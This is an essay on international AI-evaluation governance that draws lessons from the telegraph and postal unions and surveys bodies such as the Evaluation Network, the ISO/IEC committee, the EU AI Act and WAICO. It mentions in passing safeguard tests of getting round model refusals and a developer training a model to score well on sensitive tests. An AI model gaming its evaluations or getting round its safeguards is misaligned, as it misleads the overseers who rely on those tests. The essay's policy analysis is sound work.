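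The Telegraph Union was political before its founding conference opened. Prussia and Austria were competing to lead the German states, and both belonged to the telegraph union that France wanted to merge with its own western one. As Eijking recounts, France at first did not invite Austria. The Swiss persuaded France to invite it, mainly by pointing out that Austria's telegraph network led to the East. France was then establishing its rule in what is now southern Vietnam, and telegrams to Asia over the Ottoman and Russian lines would have to cross Austria.

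The Swiss had their own reasons for wanting a large conference. Their government told its delegates to support liberal rules for traffic but never to lose sight of revenue, and it wanted as many international lines as possible to cross Switzerland so that it could collect transit fees.

The experts were involved in politics too. Franz von Chauvin, the Prussian member of the committee that drafted the convention, had directed the army's field telegraphs in the war against Denmark the year before. He sat on the committee with the heads of the Danish and Austrian telegraphs, and in 1866 he directed the field telegraphs again, in the war against Austria. The committee's chairman, the Viscount de Vougy, owed his position as head of the French telegraphs partly to a cousin. A hostile newspaper later reported that his staff thought he couldn't work the apparatus.

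Eijking is convincing about who came to Paris and who expected to profit. The evidence is less informative about the rules themselves, since limiting words to seven syllables helped neither side in the contest over Germany. The work was uncontroversial partly because the delegates kept to matters of that kind and left out harder ones, such as legal disputes over cable routes.

None of this explains why members that lost a vote accepted the result. Woolf describes a congress at which the French delegate announced that France would not accept a change in a postage rate. The change passed anyway, and France signed and ratified the new convention. The alternative was to leave the Union, and according to Woolf the French government decided against that in less than a day.

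### Rules that enforce themselves

Another explanation is that members kept the rules because breaking them hurt the member that did so. Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) distinguishes coordination problems, where the agreed rule is self-enforcing, from problems in which states need ways to catch and deter cheats. Stein calls a rule self-enforcing only if breaking it immediately harms the state that does so, and the harm comes from the breach itself rather than from other states' retaliation.

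Suppose that countries A and B exchange telegrams and need a limit on the length of a word. A has crowded lines and wants every 10 letters to count as a word, while B's merchants like long words and B wants 15. The numbers are each country's gains from the exchange, on an arbitrary scale.

| | B counts by 10 letters | B counts by 15 letters |
|---|---|---|
| **A counts by 10 letters** | A gains 3, B gains 2 | A gains 0, B gains 0 |
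| **A counts by 15 letters** | A gains 0, B gains 0 | A gains 2, B gains 3 |

If the two countries count differently, their clerks dispute every bill and neither country gains anything. If both count by 10, B gains 2, which is less than it hoped for, but it would gain 0 if it switched to 15 on its own. Secret cheating is pointless for the same reason. The countries may bargain hard over which rule to adopt, but once they adopt one, neither needs an inspector. Game theorists call this Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the theatre or go dancing.

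In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other side does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) warns against treating every problem of cooperation as one. But transit fees fit the description quite well. Suppose countries A and B carry each other's mail to third countries, and each can charge the other a low or a high fee.

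| | B charges a low fee | B charges a high fee |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges a low fee** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 1, B gains 4 |
| **A charges a high fee** | A gains 4, B gains 1 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

If B charges a low fee, A gains 4 by charging a high one and 3 by charging a low one. If B charges a high fee, A gains 2 by charging a high one and 1 by charging a low one. A therefore charges a high fee either way, and so does B, so they gain 2 each when they could have had 3. Woolf describes the postal treaties before 1874 similarly. Every state tried "to make the foreigner pay", and because they all did so, everyone paid too much.

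Telegraph codes belong in the first table. It hardly matters which pattern of dots and dashes stands for a letter, so the two countries' preferences would be even closer than in the example. Nobody would understand an operator who used a private alphabet. The size and weight categories for mailed letters are similar.

Postal rates are harder to classify. A cap on transit fees belongs in the second table, because a country that raised its fee would earn more until others reacted. By Stein's definition, the cap did not enforce itself. It held because post offices checked each other's accounts, which listed every fee, and because a post office that overcharged could expect the others to reroute their mail or raise their own fees.

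Radio appears in both tables. All stations gain from following a shared frequency plan, but Marconi's company gained by refusing to answer ships that used rival equipment.

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) made the strongest case for putting communications in the first table. He argued that governments mostly agreed on what they wanted to avoid, such as interference or networks that could not connect, and fought over which of several workable rules to adopt. In the table about word lengths, the outcomes worth 3 and 2 are both efficient, meaning that neither country can gain without the other losing. Well-designed institutions cannot settle the choice between them, and Krasner thought that power usually settled it.

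Krasner grouped communications issues by how much conflict they caused. States had little conflict over allocating radio frequencies until the 1970s or over running the telephone system until the 1980s. New technology then gave some states new interests and more power, and they began to dispute the old arrangements. He found no common regime for broadcasting into other countries or for observing them from satellites. In these cases states disagreed about basic principles and a few had far more power than the rest, and "stronger states have simply done what they pleased".

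Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, list three ways in which Krasner thinks a state can use power to get the rule it prefers. It can decide who takes part, move first and leave the others to adapt, or use threats and promises to change what the others stand to gain. The unions' history has examples of each. France chose whom to invite in 1865. The other countries at Bern moved first in 1874 by agreeing to go ahead without France. The United States later used threats.

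However, Krasner may give power too much credit. Persia got its 5 centimes without having any power. Hasenclever and colleagues also point out that poorer countries used the ITU's rule of one vote per state to make richer ones take notice when members shared out frequencies and satellite positions.

If the unions worked because nobody cared about their work, they should split when a subject suddenly attracts attention. If they worked because members would hurt themselves by breaking the rules or leaving, the members should quarrel but stay together for as long as that remains true. Three recent disputes give some evidence about which explanation is right.

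### Terminal dues, 2018 to 2019

Other countries eventually faced the same problem that Persia had with the Bibles. In 1969 the Postal Union's congress in Tokyo introduced terminal dues, fees that the post office sending international mail pays to the one delivering it. Poorer countries paid lower rates, and the Union counted China among them.

The rates mattered little while people mostly sent letters. Then online shopping filled the mail with small packets that went mainly in one direction. Suppose China's post sends 100 million packets to the United States and receives 10 million back, and delivery costs $2.50 a packet in both countries, of which terminal dues cover $1.50. The American post office loses $100 million on the packets it delivers, and the Chinese one loses $10 million. If the flows were equal, the losses would cancel out.

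The US Postal Service lost about $170 million on incoming international letters and small packets in the 2017 financial year, according to its regulator. American retailers complained that a seller in China could sometimes post a small item to an American customer for less than a seller in the next town could. On 17 October 2018 the United States gave the one year's notice that the Postal Union requires of members that want to leave. It demanded that each country be able to set its own delivery charges.

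At a special congress in Geneva in September 2019, the members voted down a proposal to let every country set its own rates at once, then agreed by acclamation on a compromise. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year, including the United States, could set their own rates for packets from July 2020, up to a ceiling that started at 70 per cent of the domestic price. Other countries would change over more gradually. On 15 October, two days before the American withdrawal would have taken effect, the Union's director general stood beside President Trump in the White House with a letter cancelling it. He wrote in Union Postale's *A Year to Remember* (2019) that he would not have taken a prediction of this seriously in January.

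Postal rates had become a matter for presidents, but the union held together. Both sides had a lot to lose. The United States would have needed separate terms with post offices all over the world, and the others would have lost easy access to one of their largest markets. But the compromise moved towards the position of the country that could most credibly threaten to leave, as Krasner would have expected. A small country with the same complaint could not have brought about a special congress by threatening to leave.

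### Dubai, 2012

ITU's members did split when they met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise their treaty on international telecommunications. The treaty dated from 1988, when state monopolies still ran most countries' telephones, and it mainly covered how operators connected their national networks and paid one another. Since then, private companies had taken over many of the networks, and the internet had grown largely outside ITU.

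Some of the arguments were about money. An association of European telephone companies proposed that the network sending internet traffic pay the network delivering it, rather like terminal dues. The proposal, which would have cost American internet companies a great deal, failed.

The more serious disagreement was about whether governments should have more control over the internet. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed giving governments equal rights to manage it, then withdrew the proposal. The final treaty was milder, asking members to cooperate on network security and try to limit spam. A non-binding resolution attached to it called for all governments to have an equal role in governing the internet. The treaty stated that it did not deal with content, but the United States replied that spam is a form of content, and that a rule against it could give governments an excuse to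 control what people send.

The ITU's leaders had hoped to decide everything by consensus, but on 13 December the members voted on a sentence in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunications. It passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States announced it would not sign the treaty. The next day 89 of the 144 countries entitled to sign did so. The 55 that did not included Britain, Canada, Japan, India and most of the European Union.

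The refusals to sign had no visible effect on the service. Telephone calls between countries that had signed and those that had not went through as before, because the technical standards and commercial contracts that connected the networks did not depend on the treaty. Countries that disliked the text had no reason to compromise, since they could stay out without losing anything.

Attention alone cannot explain the split, because terminal dues also attracted plenty of it. The members in Dubai disagreed about a principle, much as in Krasner's broadcasting example, and nobody needed the new rules to keep the network running.

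### The American customs change of 2025

The third case is a breakdown in which, by the Postal Union's account, no member broke its rules. On 30 July 2025 President Trump ordered an end to the customs duty exemption for postal items worth less than $800. From 29 August, the companies that transported the mail, or firms approved by the American customs service, had to collect the duty and pay it to the customs service before an item arrived. The transport companies, which had no direct contact with senders or recipients, said they could not or would not do this.

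Postal traffic to the United States on Friday 29 August was 81 per cent lower than on the previous Friday, according to the UPU, and 88 postal operators told the UPU that they had suspended services. Over the previous year the United States had received 15 per cent of the world's postal traffic. If that share was typical of late August, the fall amounted to about 12 per cent of all the mail the UPU counts. The operators stopped because they had no way to pay the duty. The stoppage was evidently not a political protest, since it included the operators of Germany, Japan and Canada as well as China, Russia and Iran.

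The Postal Union's treaties leave customs policy to each member and let members suspend service if they notify the others. The United States was not required to consult the Union and did not. The Union wrote to the American secretary of state on 25 August, held a meeting at which American officials answered questions, and hurried to finish software that lets a post office calculate the customs duty and collect it from the sender. It began supplying the first part in early September, and services resumed over the following weeks and months as post offices found ways to pay.

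This disruption counts against a simple version of either explanation. The unions' technical rules went on enforcing themselves, in that nobody stopped using the standard barcodes and forms, but that did not keep the mail moving. A member large enough to act alone had changed something that the common rules did not cover, for reasons of trade policy. The article on technical multilateralism lists the end of the exemption among the pressures on the Union, but also notes that countries keep postal links open because "the cost of being disconnected is often too high to pay". The events of 2025 suggest that this cost deters a government only if it falls on that government, and American customers and foreign shopkeepers bore most of it.

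### Four features that usually came together

In the nineteenth century the unions' work drew little attention, most of their rules were self-enforcing, the rules were neutral about content, and governments ran most of the networks. Because these features usually occurred together, it is impossible to tell from the early record which of them mattered. The later cases help somewhat, because the features did not always occur together in them.

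| Case | Attention from governments and the public | Who lost if a member refused the rule | Did the rule touch content? | Who ran the networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a word in telegrams, 1875 | Low | The member itself | No | Mostly governments | Agreed at one conference |
| Ships' radio, 1903 to 1913 | High | Other companies' customers, while Marconi gained | No | Private companies that needed licences | Agreed in stages over ten years |
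| Dubai treaty, 2012 | High | Nobody, visibly | Disputed | Many private companies | 89 of 144 signed |
| Terminal dues, 2018 to 2019 | High | Both sides | No | Mostly public post offices | Settled within a year |
| American customs change, 2025 | High | No common rule applied | No | Post offices, with private carriers between them | Traffic fell by 81 per cent in a week |

A lack of public and political attention helped the unions but was not necessary. Governments settled the disputes over ships' radio and terminal dues while ministers and newspapers were watching. The dullness of the work probably had more effect on who negotiated than on whether they agreed. The heads of the telegraph services could quickly fix the length of a word because their superiors did not want to take part. Once presidents took an interest in small packets, postal officials could no longer settle the rates on their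 own.

Self-enforcing rules did more to hold the members together, but they work only where a country harms itself by refusing them. Most technical rules meet this condition, since an operator that uses the wrong signal cannot communicate. Rules about money meet it only partly. France could have stayed outside the Postal Union for a while and kept its high transit fees, and the United States could have left in 2019 with some harm to itself. In Dubai, countries lost almost nothing by refusing, which probably contributed as much to the 55 refusals as the argument over the internet did.

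The unions' neutrality about content explains why such different governments could join better than it explains why members obeyed. A tsar and a republic could accept the same letter weights because neither had to accept the other's view of what letters should be allowed to say. The members in Dubai tried to preserve this neutrality in writing, but they could not agree on whether a rule about spam respected it.

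A government that ran its own network could do what its delegates had promised. A postal official who agreed to a new weight limit in Bern could order his own clerks to apply it. Governments that did not run the network needed another way to control the operators, such as the licences that made Marconi's company comply. In August 2025 most post offices were willing to keep carrying mail to the United States. They stopped because the companies that flew it there would not take responsibility for collecting customs duties, and neither the post offices nor the Postal Union could order them to.

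## Who sets standards for evaluating AI today?

AI has no equivalent of the Telegraph Union, a single body whose rules nearly every network follows. As of December 2026, governments and companies write rules or guidance that bear on AI evaluation in at least seven forums. Some of these include almost every country but have nobody who tests models. The one with the most testers has ten members and no binding authority.

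### The Evaluation Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Evaluation Network) works most directly on standards for evaluating AI. Its members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Most members take part through a government institute that tests AI models or studies how to test them, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

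The American centre founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it in December 2025 after talks in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Earlier that year, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

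The Network is based on a mission statement and has no treaty. Its members meet alongside large machine-learning conferences, so most attendees are specialists, much like the heads of the telegraph services in 1865. Unlike those officials, who ran the networks they wrote rules for, the institutes don't run the models they test.

In February 2026 the Network's members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they had not settled. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, noted that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. It also said that one American aim in the Network was to "counter authoritarian influence", which would make it awkward to invite China.

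### The document of July 2026

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It draws heavily on a draft that NIST had already published and is intended for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build.

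The document covers automated evaluations, in which a computer program or another AI model marks the answers. Most of these are capability tests, which measure how well a model performs a task. An evaluator might ask a model 500 graduate-level chemistry questions and count the correct answers. The guidance follows the order of the work, from deciding what to measure and choosing an existing test to running it, keeping records and looking for errors.

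The members explicitly leave out how to build a new test and how to interpret the results. They also exclude agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task by itself, though they think many of the same practices apply. Nor do they cover safeguard tests, which check whether someone can get round the protections that make a model refuse dangerous requests, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

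Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The document would help it choose a good multiple-choice virology test and run it properly. But the document wouldn't help it find out whether amateurs with the model do better than amateurs with an internet search, because the members also excluded such studies of "human uplift". The institute also wouldn't learn from it whether people could get around the model's refusals, or what score should worry a government. The document leaves out tests of whether a model can break into practice computers with a hacker's tools, because they are agentic, although the members refer readers to other guidance on agents.

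Even within its scope, the guidance leaves most choices to the evaluator. The members warn that the number of attempts a model gets affects its score, and they ask evaluators to document how they combine the attempts, but they don't fix a number. A tester who allows one attempt and another who allows ten could therefore report very different scores for the same model, and both could plausibly have followed the guidance. A reader of the two reports could at least see why the scores differed, but the telegraph delegates of 1865 went further by agreeing on a limit of seven syllables per word.

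All of this is voluntary. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues only that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. Individual members have also published on questions the group has not settled. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, such as a chatbot with its databases and filters, instead of the model alone. Canada's argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible while withholding details of tests on biological weapons or hacking. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test will inform. The Network plans further guidance, especially on agents.

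### The ISO and IEC committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies rather than governments. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat and Wael Diab is chairman until the end of 2027.

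According to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee's work includes basic AI standards, data, trustworthiness and applications, as well as advising other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, including how to assign responsibilities and review risks. A company could follow it without testing a model for dangerous abilities. The committee has also worked on measuring performance, for example of systems that sort items into categories, but this is quite different from the tests that AISI or CAISI run on the newest models.

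ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, and each national body has one vote on them. Influence on a draft therefore depends largely on who sends experts and who offers to lead the writing, and China has put a lot of effort into both. On 24 November 2026, its market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

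At the same press conference, an official said that nearly 400 Chinese experts had registered for ISO and IEC work on AI, according to a report from China's state broadcaster, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026). The joint committee accounts for 155 registrations, and Chinese experts take part in all its working groups. An expert who sits in two groups may be counted twice in the 155.

The total of 78 seems to include standards that are still in progress. One of the official's examples, on AI models for running cities, was only an approved project, though it involved experts from 16 countries. Part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need repair had been published. The regulator gave no figures for other countries, so its count does not show China's share. But 49 of the 78 concern the use of AI in particular industries, which suggests that China's effort has gone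 mainly into applications. The item most relevant to evaluation is probably a guide to the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of a model's training. China and several other countries are drafting it, and the regulator calls it the first proposal of its kind for an international standard.

### The ITU

The ITU, the Telegraph Union's successor, has the membership that an AI evaluation body would want. Its 194 members include China, Russia, the United States and every member of the Evaluation Network except the EU, which is not a state. The ITU also has experience with binding technical rules through the Radio Regulations.

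ITU has not used that power for AI. Its AI standards are recommendations, and they mostly concern communications, such as how telephone networks can use machine learning to manage traffic. It holds a large annual summit in Geneva, AI for Good, and cooperates with ISO and IEC, whose AI committee lists it as a partner organisation. It has no staff who test advanced models, and its members have not agreed that it should do this work. After the dispute at its 2012 conference in Dubai, some of them would probably resist anything that looked like a rule on what an AI system may say.

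### The European Union

Of the seven, only the EU has a law that requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If a general-purpose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

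The Act does not specify the tests. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Evaluation Network's document cites an appendix of that chapter, which requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the score comes from the model's ability and not from a flaw in the test), external validity (the score holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone who repeats the work gets the same result). These are good requirements, but two developers could meet them with quite different tests.

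The EU also planned harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for the first set by April 2025, but the committee responsible missed the date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, largely because the standards weren't ready. The Commission's request for standards did not cover general-purpose models, so the code has to serve for those models in the meantime.

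### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, assess existing research and report to the Dialogue. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments held the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027.

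Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, so it is as inclusive as the Postal Union. But neither body writes technical standards, and the panel cannot prescribe policy and has no mandate to test models itself. The panel's reports could still help by establishing which tests researchers trust.

### China's new organisation

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, and eight more joined soon afterwards. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen of the members are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe, and they include Russia, Indonesia,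 Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa. Together they have about two-fifths of the world's population, though a Chinese estimate puts their share of both territory and population at nearly half.

By November, the World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement establishing it, and a spokesman said the organisation was still being set up (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government published its decision to accept the agreement on 18 November (Sputnik, 2026, *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定*).

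WAICO has a treaty, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat, which on paper gives it more structure than the Evaluation Network. Any state can join. Its first priority is to help developing countries get access to AI through training, joint research and the exchange of technology. It also aims to match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, and to support the UN. Evaluation is not among these priorities, though the treaty mentions safe and trustworthy AI in general terms.

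The founders have also promised that joining the organisation will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). The postal treaty of 1874 similarly attracted members by leaving domestic laws and existing agreements alone, but it also had a common letter rate that every member applied. WAICO has not yet produced any common rules. Most of its members have limited technical capacity of their own, so SESEC leaves open whether they will end up adopting Chinese standards in practice.

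### The White House Accord

The seventh arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

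The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also promised to publish a plan by the end of 2026 for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity (CFi.CN, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*, 2026). Reviews by their boards are set for January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

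The Accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Political pressure to meet deadlines agreed with the White House may be enough to keep companies on schedule for the first few months.

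The announced deadlines do not include a common test, which is the larger problem for comparing models. Each company hires its own auditor, and two auditors could examine different risks in different ways. The January standards concern controls inside the companies. The Evaluation Network wrote its guidance for outside testers of roughly this kind, and the United States belongs to the Network, so the auditors could adopt it. The announced terms do not require them to, and the guidance would cover only part of their work. The Accord also has no foreign signatories, and some large American developers, including Microsoft and Amazon, are not among the six.

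### Where the memberships meet

| Body | Members | Legal force | Latest output | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Network | Nine countries and the EU | None | Guidance on automated tests, July 2026 | China is outside, and agents and safeguards are not covered |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including China's and America's | Voluntary standards | Standards in progress, including a guide to generative AI risks | Little on testing the most capable models |
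| ITU | 194 states | Binding for radio, voluntary for AI | Recommendations, mostly on communications | No model testing |
| EU | 27 states | Binding law with a voluntary code | Code of practice, July 2025 | Harmonised standards late, and tests not specified |
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members, with 40 experts on the panel | Advisory | First Dialogue, July 2026 | No technical standards |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | A treaty that members are still ratifying | Founding agreement, July 2026 | No work on evaluation so far |
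| White House Accord | Six American companies and the US government | None | Deadlines for auditors and controls, December 2026 | No common test |

Kenya is the only country on SESEC's list of WAICO members that also belongs to the Evaluation Network. If the 27 EU countries count as Network members through the EU, WAICO and the Network together cover 71 countries. On that count, more than 120 ITU members, including India, belong to neither. France belongs to the Network both in its own right and through the EU. A Belgian delegate complained in Rome about Britain's two votes, but double membership matters little while the Network issues only guidance.

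China and the United States both take part in three of the seven venues, the ISO/IEC committee, ITU and the UN, but none of the three specialises in testing advanced models. The Evaluation Network has that expertise but few members and no authority. The EU has legal authority, but only over companies that want access to its market. No body combines wide membership, evaluation expertise and binding rules. ITU comes closest on membership and legal experience but is probably the furthest from having the expertise.

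The Network's methods are most likely to reach China through the ISO/IEC AI committee. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, lists 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. The list includes eight of the Network's nine countries, all except Kenya, as well as Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa from WAICO. The AI committee's membership may differ slightly.

AISI expects the Network's work to need coordination with standards bodies. Yet the Evaluation Network is not on the ISO/IEC committee's list of partner organisations, which includes ITU, the European Commission, the World Trade Organization and MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. The institutes that test the newest models can still send their ideas through their national standards bodies, where those ideas compete with every other proposal.

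## Would rival countries join an AI evaluation body and stay in it?

A country outside the Postal Union could not easily exchange mail with its members, which gave it a reason to join. But an AI model works wherever someone installs it or connects to it, so a government that ignores other countries' evaluation standards can still use foreign models and sell its own. It can even use the standards without joining the body that wrote them, because bodies such as the Evaluation Network publish their guidance.

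An AI evaluation body would therefore need to give countries some other reason to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper left open how to get states to take part. Governments could offer one another benefits such as mutual recognition of tests, access to markets, help with testing and early warning of incidents.

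### Ten test regimes or one

Mutual recognition is an agreement that a test done properly in one country counts in the others. Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in ten jurisdictions, and each insists on its own test before release. The developer has to prepare for ten tests, let ten groups of officials use an unreleased model, and wait for the slowest group. If all ten jurisdictions recognise each other's tests, the developer needs only one. If only five do, it needs six, one for the group and one for each of the other five.

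Recognition also changes the mistakes that testers make. Suppose that any one test fails 5 per cent of safe models and passes 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and that the testers' mistakes are independent.

| Countries that recognise each other's tests | Tests needed | Chance that a safe model fails at least one | Chance that a dangerous model passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40% | Almost zero |
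| Five | 6 | 26% | 0.006% |
| All ten | 1 | 5% | 20% |

Testers often use the same public question sets and would miss the same dangers, so ten tests would catch fewer dangerous models than the table suggests. A government that mainly fears missing a danger still has some reason to keep its own test, but if its main fear is losing access to new models, it has a reason to accept tests run by others.

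It is also unclear what a government would be recognising. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that many researchers consider evaluation an immature science and that rewording a test's prompts can change a model's score significantly. They quote AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. This suggests a narrower form of recognition, in which a government could accept another institute's finding that a model answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly but decide for itself whether that score was too high.

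Small developers would gain most. If each test cost $1 million, ten would cost $10 million. That is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but a start-up might not be able to pay it. Ho and colleagues add that inconsistent national rules could make developers unwilling to offer their models in some countries, so people in small markets would gain too.

Few developers now face anything like ten regimes. The EU requires tests of the most capable models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover what a model may say, and testers elsewhere are unlikely to want to certify that. In the United States, early government access to new models is voluntary, at least on paper. A country that requires no test has little to gain from recognising other countries' tests.

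Mutual recognition would also do little to keep members in. If one of the ten countries left, a developer selling in all of them would need only two tests, one for that country and one for the other nine. By contrast, a country that left the Postal Union would have lost its common terms with every other member at once. Developers from a country that never joined would also need only two tests. Members could change this by recognising tests only for developers based in member countries, but the agreement would then restrict trade as well as save paperwork.

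### Certification as a condition of trade

In 2023 Robert Trager, a co-author of Ho's proposal, and other colleagues developed the harsher version, called jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would certify governments instead of companies or models, after checking that each government supervised its AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

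If a car maker uses AI to design its cars and its government doesn't supervise AI developers, the certified countries stop buying the cars. The car maker then has a strong reason to lobby its government to join, even if it doesn't care about AI safety. The higher postage on letters to countries outside the Postal Union followed the same logic, but with much less at stake.

Countries with large markets or important chip suppliers would have the most power in such a scheme, and small trading countries would find it hardest to stay out. But threatening to refuse an outsider's products works only if the members can do without them. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, as reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner,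 Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the American think tank Brookings. A scheme without the United States would require its members to refuse American AI, which many of their companies rely on.

The United States might not even qualify for certification. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing. An inspector could hardly certify that a government supervises its developers if that government had no legal power to stop them.

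China would have a different objection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, combines domestic regulation and the sharing of AI's benefits with joint limits on selling essential inputs to countries that do not take part. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese officials would probably see certification as a new justification for those restrictions. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they expect rivals to distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

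### Tools, training and warnings

Many governments might join for help with testing. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with two AI specialists could benefit from a body that trained its staff, lent it software and let it run tests alongside experienced institutes. The body could reserve training places for its members, which it could not do with published guidance.

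China is already making offers of this kind. At the ITU's summit in Geneva that month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative calling on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks.

The countries with the best testers would risk the most by joining and gain the least. Questions that test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen are themselves sensitive, and a developer that obtained them could train its model to score well. In a 2024 study described by Hatz, Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because explaining them could expose sensitive information. Rivals could therefore share test software, record formats and training courses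 more easily than the tests that matter most.

Incident warnings have a similar problem. Suppose a company in one country discovers that a freely downloadable model helps users break into hospital computers. Copies are already running around the world, so a prompt warning would help every other country. The government that sends the warning gains nothing immediately and may reveal a weakness in its own hospitals. It would send one only if it expected warnings in return, so a warning system needs members that expect to deal with each other for years.

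The members would also have to agree on what an incident is. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions, because incompatible reporting methods could make the totals meaningless. Rival countries would find it harder to agree than two American states.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

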